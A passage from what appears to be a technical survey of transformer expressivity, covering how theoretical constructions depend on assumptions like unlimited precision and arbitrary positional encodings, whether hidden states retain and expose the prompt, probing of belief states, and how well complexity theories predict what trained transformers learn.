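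The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Dooley and colleagues allow numbers with infinitely many digits and positional encodings of any size, and count every output above zero as a yes. Kövér and colleagues limit the size of the weights and require a fixed margin between yes and no outputs.

One can find out what a construction relies on by changing the function it computes and seeing which component has to change. That component usually does most of the computing.

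### Encodings that contain the answers

Positional encodings can store the answers to much simpler questions as well as to the halting problem. For example, they can store the values of any function of four-bit strings that depends only on the number of ones. A start token occupies position 0, and the encoding at position $j$ holds the answer for strings with $j$ ones. One attention head finds the fraction of ones, and a second fetches the answer from the matching position. If the question is whether the string has two or four ones, positions 0 to 4 hold 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Only these stored bits need to change to compute a different function.

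Dooley and colleagues prove in general that a single set of weights computes every function of this kind on bit strings of every length, given a suitable encoding for each function and length. The PARITY construction that fetches $(-1)^j$ has the same design, but it is more informative because a simple formula gives $(-1)^j$ at every position.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that several earlier proofs wrote the entire circuit being simulated into the positional encodings. Attention then only has to follow the connections between gates that the encodings already specify.

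The accepted repair is a uniformity condition, which limits how hard the encodings and weights may be to compute. Several versions are in use:

- Pérez and colleagues require a Turing machine to compute the encoding in linear time.
- In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues suggest a time limit that is polynomial in $\log N$ for inputs of up to $N$ tokens, so roughly polynomial in the number of digits of $N$.
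- Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, use L-uniformity, under which a Turing machine with logarithmic memory must be able to write out the whole transformer for each length.
- The strictest version, full uniformity, requires the same weights and the same encoding scheme at every length. The three-layer PARITY construction of Kozachinskiy and Steifer meets it.

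Even a positional encoding that takes little compute can give a transformer values it could not compute itself. The paper on masked diffusion models supplies each position with its number, the input length, and some quotients and remainders. Division and remainders lie outside AC0, so a constant-precision transformer could not compute them from the position alone. Svete and colleagues say it is an open question how the complexity of the encoding affects what transformers can compute.

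Although permissive assumptions weaken a construction, they strengthen a proof of impossibility. In *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023), Barceló and colleagues allow the positional encoding to be any function of position and input length, so their proof that transformers with unique-hard attention cannot recognize certain AC0 languages holds for every such encoding.

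### Width that grows with the input

The slot construction shows what feed-forward networks can represent, because attention only brings the input to one position, and representing a different function requires changing only the feed-forward readout.

The same objection applies to theories that count only the information passing between positions and allow unlimited computation at each one. Altabaa and colleagues found that such theories predict success on many tasks that transformers fail to learn.

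A hidden state needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits to distinguish $N$ positions, or 20 bits for a million positions, so some growth is unavoidable as $N$ increases. Svete and colleagues call the product of width and precision the volume, and they require it to grow at least logarithmically.

If a computation needs more space than that, the usual solution is padding, which appends blank tokens to the input. Each blank token has its own hidden state of fixed width, so padding spreads the work over many positions, and the same weights can serve every input length. Svete and colleagues prove that L-uniform transformers with constant depth, logarithmic precision and polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly L-uniform TC0. Constant width is enough for this result, and polynomial width doesn't let the transformers compute anything more.

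The standard padding constructions use about one blank token per gate, so simulating a circuit with $N^2$ gates on an input of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens takes about a million blank tokens. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, transformers whose volume grows only logarithmically cannot compute everything in these circuit classes, unless long-standing expectations about circuit size are wrong.

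### Numbers with unlimited digits

Unlimited precision lets a single weight hold an uncomputable number. Chaitin's constant $\Omega$ is the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts. Its first $k$ binary digits would be enough to determine which programs of up to $k$ bits halt, so no algorithm can compute all of its digits. Dooley and colleagues consider the strings in which the fraction of ones is below $\Omega$. A uniform attention head computes the fraction, and the readout compares it with the stored threshold $\Omega$. With a threshold of ½, the same design would check whether zeros outnumber ones, so all the additional power comes from the digits of $\Omega$.

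Unlimited precision also lets one number hold a text of any length, for example as a position-weighted sum. Merrill and colleagues argued in 2022 that average-hard attention can therefore decide any language, by packing the string into one number and having the feed-forward layer decide. Dooley and colleagues show that this fails for a network of fixed size, because extracting digits from a number is harder than storing them in it.

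The $k$-th binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 equals 1 on $2^{k-1}$ separate intervals. Suppose a transformer receives the number as one input coordinate and its other inputs are fixed. The numbers it accepts form at most $2^{cn^4}$ intervals, where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant that depends on the transformer. The transformer therefore cannot read digits whose position grows faster than $n^4$.

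A related argument shows that a transformer of fixed size cannot compute some functions at any precision. The VC dimension of an architecture is the largest number of inputs to which it can give every combination of yes and no answers. Dooley and colleagues prove that, for a transformer of fixed size, this number grows at most like $n^4$, where $n$ is the input length. Some functions of strings over six symbols depend only on how often each symbol occurs. There are about $n^5/120$ possible combinations of counts, and a function may give each one any answer. For long inputs, $n^5$ outgrows $n^4$, so there are functions of this kind that no transformer of that size computes, even if its weights and encodings change with the length in an uncomputable way. Unlike the limit on tracking five objects, this result does not assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

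The standard fix is to allow only about $\log n$ bits per number, which keeps a single pass within TC0. In the constructions of Svete and colleagues, only the intermediate values need precision that grows with $n$, so the weights can be stored with fewer bits.

In fixed-point arithmetic, rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Svete and colleagues note that constructions can use this to compute nonlinear functions with linear parts of the network. Dooley and colleagues do not cover rounding in their theorems. They argue that trained models do not exploit it, since these models keep working when engineers reduce their precision.

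### Imitating hard attention with softmax

Hahn's limit, by which changing one input token moves the output by at most order $1/n$, holds under four conditions:

- attention uses ordinary softmax
- the number and values of the parameters do not depend on $n$
- the positional encodings stay within fixed bounds
- the operations at each position can enlarge differences only by a bounded factor

With hard attention, changing the selected token can change the output completely. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, explain that softmax attention can match this only if one of the other three conditions is dropped or the model rescales its attention scores.

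Suppose a head has to find the most recent position that satisfies some condition and return the bit stored there. In an input of $n$ tokens, let position $j$ score $3j$, plus $6n$ if it satisfies the condition. Being more recent adds less than $3n$ to a position's score, so a position that fails the condition always scores lower than one that satisfies it. Among the positions that satisfy it, each has at least $e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight of the one before. Even if all 1,000 positions of an input satisfy the condition, the last one gets 95% of the weight. The head's output is always within ¼ of the correct bit, so a feed-forward layer can round it to exactly 0 or 1, and errors do not build up from layer to layer.

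These scores come from encodings of the form $j/n$, which stay below 1, multiplied by a factor of $n$. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of $1/n$ does the same thing. The encodings can also grow instead:

| Operation to imitate | Factor on the scores | Size of the encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, or most recent match | $n$ | constant |
| The same, without scaling | 1 | $n$ |
| Comparing counts | $n$ | $n^2$ |
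| The same, without scaling | 1 | $n^3$ |
| Any average-hard transformer with a gap of $1/n^k$ | $n^k \log n$ | unchanged |

The gap in the last row is the smallest difference between the best score and the next best. That row applies when the encodings grow at most polynomially. The imitation keeps the original weights and can match the original's outputs as closely as required. For $k = 2$ and 1,000 tokens, $n^k \log n$ is about 7 million, and the formula omits a constant that grows exponentially with depth. For a constant gap, the factor is only of order $\log n$. Chiang and Cholak tested scaling of this size in trained models and found that it can improve length generalization.

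Rounding after attention is another option, but it needs a larger feed-forward network. Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that rounding numbers to $p$ bits with $\ell$ layers of $m$ ReLU units requires $(2m)^\ell \ge 2^p$. For a million positions, $p$ is about 20, so one layer needs more than 500,000 units and two layers need at least 512 each.

Svete and colleagues prove that L-uniform softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can exactly reproduce average-hard attention transformers. It is still open whether a single set of weights can do this for all input lengths.

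Unique-hard attention is, in one respect, too weak a model of softmax attention. Theories based on it imply that transformers cannot compute MAJORITY, but Altabaa and colleagues found that small models learn it.

### The constant inside layer normalization

The softmax construction for PARITY stays confident on long strings only if layer normalization leaves out $\varepsilon$, the small constant that software adds to the variance. With the constant included, normalization turns the construction's signal $s$, stored as the pair $s$ and $-s$, into

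$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

The signal is about $2/n^2$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization raises it to 0.99 for $n = 10$, but only to 0.06 for $n = 100$ and 0.0006 for $n = 1{,}000$.

Kövér and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. The output must be at least $\xi$ for yes and at most $-\xi$ for no, where $\xi$ is a positive number that does not depend on the input length $N$. If a function is not constant at length $N$, flipping bits one at a time can turn a string with the answer yes into one with the answer no. At least one of those flips changes the answer, so it must move the output by at least $2\xi$. But with $\varepsilon > 0$ and bounded weights and encodings, one flip moves the output by at most $C/N$, where $C$ does not depend on $N$. So when $N > C/(2\xi)$, the transformer cannot recognize any non-constant function with margin $\xi$.

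The theorem applies even to deciding whether a string contains the letter b. Transformers can still succeed on strings of bounded length, because their weights can depend on the maximum length. For example, if $x$ is the fraction of b's, the output $2Nx - 1$ has a margin of 1 on every string of up to $N$ letters, but the weight $2N$ must grow with $N$.

The constant $C$ can also be enormous. Each layer can amplify a difference by up to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 317 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. The bound multiplies these factors over all layers and squares the result, which gives about $10^{60}$ for 12 layers. A real model may fail at much shorter lengths, but the theorem does not determine which. Kövér and colleagues themselves trained transformers that reliably returned the first bit of a string at moderate lengths, although the theorem rules this out for long inputs.

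A second result limits how many functions one architecture with bounded weights can recognize with this margin. The limit is the same at every input length, whereas the number of yes-or-no functions on $N$ bits is $2^{2^N}$.

A paper whose construction relies on normalization should state whether $\varepsilon$ is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the paper can give a maximum input length or let some weights, encodings or attention scores grow with length. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, a transformer can compute PARITY with a fixed margin at every length, but only for a set of weights with zero volume.

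### A program in the embedding

A construction can also move a model's weights into its input. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) defines a universal transformer as one whose layers never change and which can imitate any transformer of a given size when given a suitable token embedding. (An older looped architecture has the same name.) The imitated transformers consist only of attention layers.

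A target model with one layer and one head multiplies each token vector $x$ by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The embedding can compute these products in advance and store them in separate blocks. The fixed layer then needs only matrices of zeros and ones that select the right block. A second layer would multiply a weighted average of the vectors $xW_V$ by its own query matrix $W'_Q$. Multiplying before averaging gives the same result, so the embedding can store $xW_VW'_Q$ as well.

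With several heads per layer, information can pass through any head in each layer, and it is multiplied by different matrices along each path. The embedding needs a block for each of the $H^L$ paths through $L$ layers of $H$ heads. For 12 layers and vectors of 64 coordinates, the construction has a width of 1,664 with one head per layer and about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ with 12 heads. Liu and colleagues prove that any method that reproduces the target's attention weights needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$ when $H \ge 2$.

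Random weights in the fixed layers also work with probability 1, given enough width. In experiments on balancing parentheses and on repeated induction-head lookups, models with fixed layers and trained embeddings reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

The embedding holds a program rather than a list of answers, and the fixed layers still compute the attention weights. The program is finite and easy to calculate from the target's weights, so the construction meets the usual uniformity conditions. But it does not show that a language model can do without trained attention weights. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so their multiplications could not be precomputed in the embedding.

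### Assumptions and deployed models

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Do deployed models satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encodings may be any function | Storing a circuit or the answers to an undecidable problem | No; they use simple formulas or a learned table of limited length |
| Width grows with the input | Collecting the input at one position and leaving the rest to the feed-forward layer | No; width stays the same at every input length |
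| Unlimited precision | Storing any text or an uncomputable constant in one number | No; they typically use 16 bits or fewer |
| Hard attention | Retrieving one token exactly at any length | No; softmax comes close if the gap between scores is large enough |
| Normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ | Enlarging arbitrarily small differences to full size | No; $\varepsilon$ is typically about $10^{-5}$ |
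| An embedding wide enough for another model's weights | Imitating any attention-only model of a given size with fixed layers | No; the width needed for many layers and heads is far too large |

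## What trained hidden states retain of the prefix

In a constructed transformer, someone has chosen weights that store the prefix. Training only adjusts the weights to predict the next token, which a model could do while discarding much of the prefix. Yet *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, both before and after training. Experiments on trained models address the harder question of what the states hold in a form that the rest of the network can use.

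### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof fixes two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the weights $\theta$ as the variable. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final hidden state at the last token of $s$. The prompts collide, meaning that they share a state, exactly where

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

is zero. The argument has four steps:

1. The function $h$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and quotients preserve this property. The proof assumes a smooth activation function such as GELU, and layer normalization with a positive constant $\varepsilon$.
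2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, the layers can do nothing, so that the last state is just the token embedding plus the positional encoding. If they differ earlier, one head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token there.
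3. Random initialization draws the weights from a continuous distribution, which hits a set of volume zero with probability zero. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A gradient step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and outside a set of volume zero it is locally invertible. It therefore cannot squeeze a region that has volume into the set of collisions, and the probability of a collision stays zero after any finite number of steps.

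In the simplest case, the prompts are the single letters a and b, and their embeddings are the numbers $x$ and $y$. The prompts collide only when $x = y$. The pairs with $x = y$ form a line in the plane of possible pairs, and a random point in the plane is almost surely not on it.

Choosing weights by hand can still create a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Some architectures also have collisions that no weights can remove. If relative distances inside the softmax are the only positional information and there is no start token, the prefixes 0 and 00 always have the same hidden state. Then $h$ is zero everywhere and the second step fails. The theorem also doesn't cover most hand-written constructions, because they use ReLU or hard attention and set many weights to exactly zero.

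### Searching for collisions

The theorem guarantees no minimum distance between states, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured it. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs in six language models. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. For four of the models, the smallest distances were:

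| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, appended every possible next token to each, and compared about 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

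These tests leave out long prompts that differ in one early token, which should be much harder to separate. Two texts sampled at random usually differ in many places, and the second test changes only the last token, whose embedding reaches the last state directly through the residual connection. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with bounded weights, changing a single token moves the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ on inputs of $N$ tokens.

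A small difference between two numbers is more likely to survive rounding if the numbers themselves are small. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart near 1 but 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights of the models they tested to 4 or 8 bits, but rounding weights is different from rounding hidden states. When hidden states are stored at 16 bits per coordinate, collisions must exist. By the storage bound, one state of Llama-3.1-8B cannot take a different value for every prompt of 3,900 tokens.

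### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own hidden state, someone who obtains the state could in principle work out the prompt. The SIPIT algorithm does this using the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

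On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT tolerates errors in the states as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between two candidates' states.

Recovering a prompt is far easier from all its hidden states than from the last one alone. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover 20 tokens. With only the last state, an exhaustive search would face about $10^{94}$ possible prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. SIPIT's success shows that each token can be recovered from its state once the earlier tokens are known. This is a much weaker result than showing that a state stores the whole prefix in a readable form.

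Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant that also uses the states at every position. It adjusts an arbitrary input vector until the model's state matches the target, and only then tries real tokens, choosing those nearest to that vector. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small, it exactly recovered 66.9% of prompts when it checked up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 tokens and twice as many optimization steps. Most failures occurred on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. In a comparison on 100 of the prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

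Within ten tokens, changing an earlier token also alters the later states by far more than rounding error. The total mismatch with the target states stayed around $10^{-11}$ for correctly recovered prompts, but ended up roughly ten orders of magnitude higher after a wrong token.

### Identifying a prefix is not enough to use it

The injectivity theorem applies even to an untrained model with random weights. Such a model's last hidden state identifies the prompt, but the model cannot answer questions about it. Injectivity is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to retain information about the prompt.

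Injectivity guarantees only that some function recovers, say, the third token from the hidden state. That function may be far too complex for the next layer to compute, so injectivity does not imply that the model stores tokens in slots that the next layer could read directly.

Linear probes can find information that is easy to read, but the model may not use it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers change part of a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. One common intervention is patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a run on a different input.

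### Beliefs about a hidden process

A model often needs only a summary of the prefix to make predictions. For example, a machine might repeat three steps forever: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point does not know which step comes next, but can assign a probability to each. These probabilities form the observer's belief state.

After seeing 01, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability ½. The token after that is certainly 0 in the first case but is 0 with probability ¼ in the second. The two belief states therefore differ even though they give the same probabilities for the next token.

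The machine is an example of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Let $\eta$ be the row vector of beliefs, and let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After the token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

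In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of such processes and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the transformer's hidden state. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states of its own, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 coordinates of the final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

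In Mess3, a linear map also converts next-token probabilities into beliefs, so the result could reflect only the model's predictions. A second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Distances between the beliefs that the regression recovered matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. However, the regression needed the hidden states of all layers together.

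A recurrent network would have to keep such distinctions to predict later tokens well. A transformer can go back to the earlier tokens instead, so it isn't obvious that it has to keep them. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require the linear form, which training produced in these models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around the space of possible beliefs until the final pattern emerges.

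### Changing a model's beliefs

The 2024 experiments used only probes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) added interventions and tested ordinary language models instead. They gave six open models 20,000 letters generated by each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, and trained probes on the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, the probes' $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

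Some of this score came from general structure in the hidden states. For most types of process, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous letter. They usually scored higher on sequences from the full process, and the difference was larger where theory predicted it.

Balcells and colleagues changed the hidden states at the last ten positions to match the beliefs for a different sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction moved to the one implied by the new belief, with an accuracy close to that of the unaltered model. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. However, the next-token probabilities are a linear part of the belief, and that part alone could have caused the change. Whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions is unresolved.

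In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting automata. The beliefs about each automaton occupied separate parts of the hidden state, and probes recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one automaton with a different belief about it closed about 98% of the gap to the correct new prediction, although this did not work for every process they tried. Storing the beliefs separately takes fewer dimensions because the dimensions add instead of multiplying. If each automaton has three states and the second emits one of three symbols, separate beliefs take 10 dimensions and a joint belief takes 26.

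Belief states can also have curved shapes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied language models that had to infer the mean and spread of a distribution from the prompt. It found that steering a model along the curve was cleaner than steering it in a straight line, which tended to change both quantities at once.

A probe can read information from a hidden state even where editing that information doesn't change the model's output as predicted. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examined a language model fine-tuned to make recommendations in a Bayesian way. Editing its beliefs across many tokens in layers 18 to 25 changed its recommendations largely as predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A probe could still read the beliefs in the upper layers, but editing them there had no such effect.

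### Tracking rearrangements and boxes

Knowing what a hidden state contains doesn't tell us how the model computed it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) compared trained models with constructions for tracking three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They mostly fine-tuned Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

The main test changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original hidden states at one layer, from the start of the input up to some position. If this brought back the original answer, the restored states contained the information the model still needed. In the construction where each layer combines twice as many rearrangements as the one before, the part that must be restored should grow exponentially with depth.

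Some models matched this pattern, and probes for the current arrangement also improved at the predicted rate. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then found the rest much as the first group did. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model worked through the rearrangements one at a time or used the constant-depth method that exists for three objects.

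Even the order of the training data could determine which of the two methods a model learned. The models that combined rearrangements directly generally did better on longer sequences. In most of them, no linear probe could detect whether the number of swaps was even, although this follows from the arrangement. Li and colleagues stress that a model using one of these algorithms must match its predicted patterns, but a match doesn't prove that the model uses it.

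Pretrained models handle a similar task in ordinary English differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and finally ask what one box contains. At the last token before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B could predict with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes could detect whether the text had mentioned an object at all.

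In exact arithmetic, the last state identifies the whole text and therefore the contents of every box, but a linear probe could not read most of this information. The model seems to gather the relevant information only when the question specifies a box. Interventions support this account. Tang and colleagues ran the model on a text with different objects in a different order, then inserted signals from the middle layers of that run into a run on the original text. The model then named the objects at the corresponding positions in the original text. The signals evidently encoded a position in the text, which later heads used to fetch the object, much as a constructed lookup head does.

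The model handles the removal of an object less reliably. It tags the object in a way that suppresses it as an answer for every box, not just the box it left. Tang and colleagues predicted new kinds of errors from this and found them in the model's answers. Cancelling the tag corrected some of these errors.

### Brackets without a stack

The textbook method for matching several types of brackets uses a stack, a list in which the most recent open bracket is on top. A two-layer transformer can imitate a stack with a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer models on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Across 40 random initializations,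 the patterns differed from one another by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues explain this variety with a theorem. After "[()", the pair "()" no longer matters, because only the square bracket is still open. A two-layer model whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth can predict correctly at every length only if the contributions of each matching pair cancel before normalization. The theorem sets the constant $\varepsilon$ to zero and makes a few further assumptions. Many attention patterns meet this condition on matching pairs, including uniform attention. An opening bracket can contribute a vector and its partner the negative of that vector, so only open brackets remain in the sum. This amounts to a slot encoding with one slot per nesting depth. Models that Wen and colleagues restricted to uniform attention reached over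 99% accuracy.

The theorem also predicts which models should work on longer inputs. Models in which matching pairs cancelled less completely did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Penalizing models for changing their output when a balanced string was added before the input improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

A single weight matrix is no more reliable than attention as a guide to what a transformer computes. Wen and colleagues prove that two prunings of a large random transformer can approximate transformers with different functions, even though any one chosen matrix is the same in both prunings.

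Even perfect accuracy on the training data may not determine which rule a model follows. *Patterning* (2026) describes an experiment with one type of bracket in which every training string is either correctly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model can fit this data by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The two rules give different answers on strings such as ")(", which has equal counts but is not correctly nested. In a similar setting, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that one type of attention head was more common in models that checked the nesting. Replacing such a head's attention with a uniform average made models follow the nesting rule more closely, so the head's presence helped predict the rule even though the head did not implement it.

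Larger models can contain several methods for the same task. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close brackets in code. Many attention heads and feed-forward units promoted an answer independently. Some were reliable across many inputs, while others often favoured the wrong token, and the models made errors when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones. Steering the models to correct this raised the accuracy of some from 0% to around 100%, which shows that those models already had components that could find the right answer.

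Some trained models appear to run programs like those theorists write by hand. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) rewrites trained transformers as equivalent RASP programs, then uses interventions to find a small part of each program that is enough for the task. The method often produced a short, readable program when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, where a short program is most likely to exist.

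## Whether training finds the constructed solutions

For at least one task, training finds almost exactly the weights that theorists had written down. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where the vector $w$ is different in every prompt, and then one more vector $x$. The model has to predict $w \cdot x$. One method is to start from a guess of zero and take a single step of gradient descent on the squared error. With $n$ pairs and step size $\eta$, this gives

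$$\hat w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The second formula describes an attention head without the softmax, with query $x$, keys $x_i$ and values $y_i$. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that a single layer of this linear attention learned weights very close to the construction, even with few training tasks. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for one layer, the weights that minimize the training loss implement one step of gradient descent, with a matrix that adapts the step to the data. For deeper models, they proved only that some weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero implement one step per layer, and training may not end at those weights.

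These models have no softmax and solve one family of problems. Altabaa and colleagues compared theory with training on a much wider range of tasks.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

They derived predictions from seven theories for 19 tasks. Six of the theories concern expressivity: star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP, massively parallel computation (MPC) and BAPO. Under each of these, a task is easy if the theory's abstract model can do it at every input length, and hard otherwise. The seventh theory, sensitivity, concerns learnability. It predicts failure when flipping one random input bit is likely to change the answer, however long the input is. It applies only to functions of bits, so it covers nine of the tasks.

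In the first experiment, every model had four layers, a width of 256 and rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Altabaa and colleagues trained separate models for inputs of size 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five random seeds. Each run took 2,048 steps on batches of 256 examples, so a run with the largest training set saw each example eight times. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores zero, and graded a task as easy if any run at size 256 scored at least 90% on this scale. When yes and no are equally likely, a score of 90% means that 95% of answers are correct.

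The second experiment tested length generalization on every task, as for Any. A single model trained on sizes 8 to 32 had to stay above the threshold at every test size up to 256. The 27 architectures combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings. A third experiment gave the tasks to pretrained language models.

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. Its last row adds a comparison, the score for simply predicting "hard" every time.

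| Theory | Same length as in training (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Of the theories that cover every task, C-RASP made the best predictions in all three experiments. TC0 and MPC classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, and in the first experiment they did slightly worse than always predicting failure. For pretrained models, no theory did as well as always predicting failure.

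Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. An "easy" prediction usually rests on a construction, or just on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible, and neither implies that training will succeed. The scores depend on the choice of tasks. Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which the theories disagree and counted closely related tasks separately.

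### Where the predictions went wrong

Small transformers learned MAJORITY and kept solving it on longer inputs, although it counts as hard under the star-free, AC0 and BAPO criteria. Recognizing lopsided strings would not have been enough, because the number of ones is within 8 of half in about 70% of random 256-bit strings. The result is strong evidence that real transformers use averaging over many positions, which hard attention leaves out.

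C-RASP has the opposite weakness: it can average but cannot look things up. It wrongly predicts that transformers will fail to return the symbol at a given position, which the models learned at every size. It also predicts failure on the induction task, which can be chained into several hops. In the sequence d b a d c a c a, the last symbol is a, the latest earlier a is in sixth place, and the symbol after it is c, so the first hop returns c. The second hop starts from that c, finds the earlier c in fifth place and returns the a after it. A third hop returns d.

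The models that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned one hop, and 5 of the 27 architectures still solved it at length 256. They solved two hops only at length 8 and never solved three. Yet weights that solve two or three hops should exist for these four-layer models, because Altabaa and colleagues cite a construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that needs only three layers. C-RASP correctly predicts the failures at two and three hops, but the limit behind that prediction also rules out one hop, which the models learned.

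Some failures depended on small details of the task. In one task, the model had to compute the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions, which it had to infer from the training data. At least one run succeeded at every size, but from size 64 upwards at most one in 25 did. When the prompt specified the positions instead, the models failed to learn the task, although a construction for two bits needs only two lookups and a four-row truth table. Models that had to compute AND or OR of the specified bits succeeded up to sizes between 16 and 64, and more data seemed to help.

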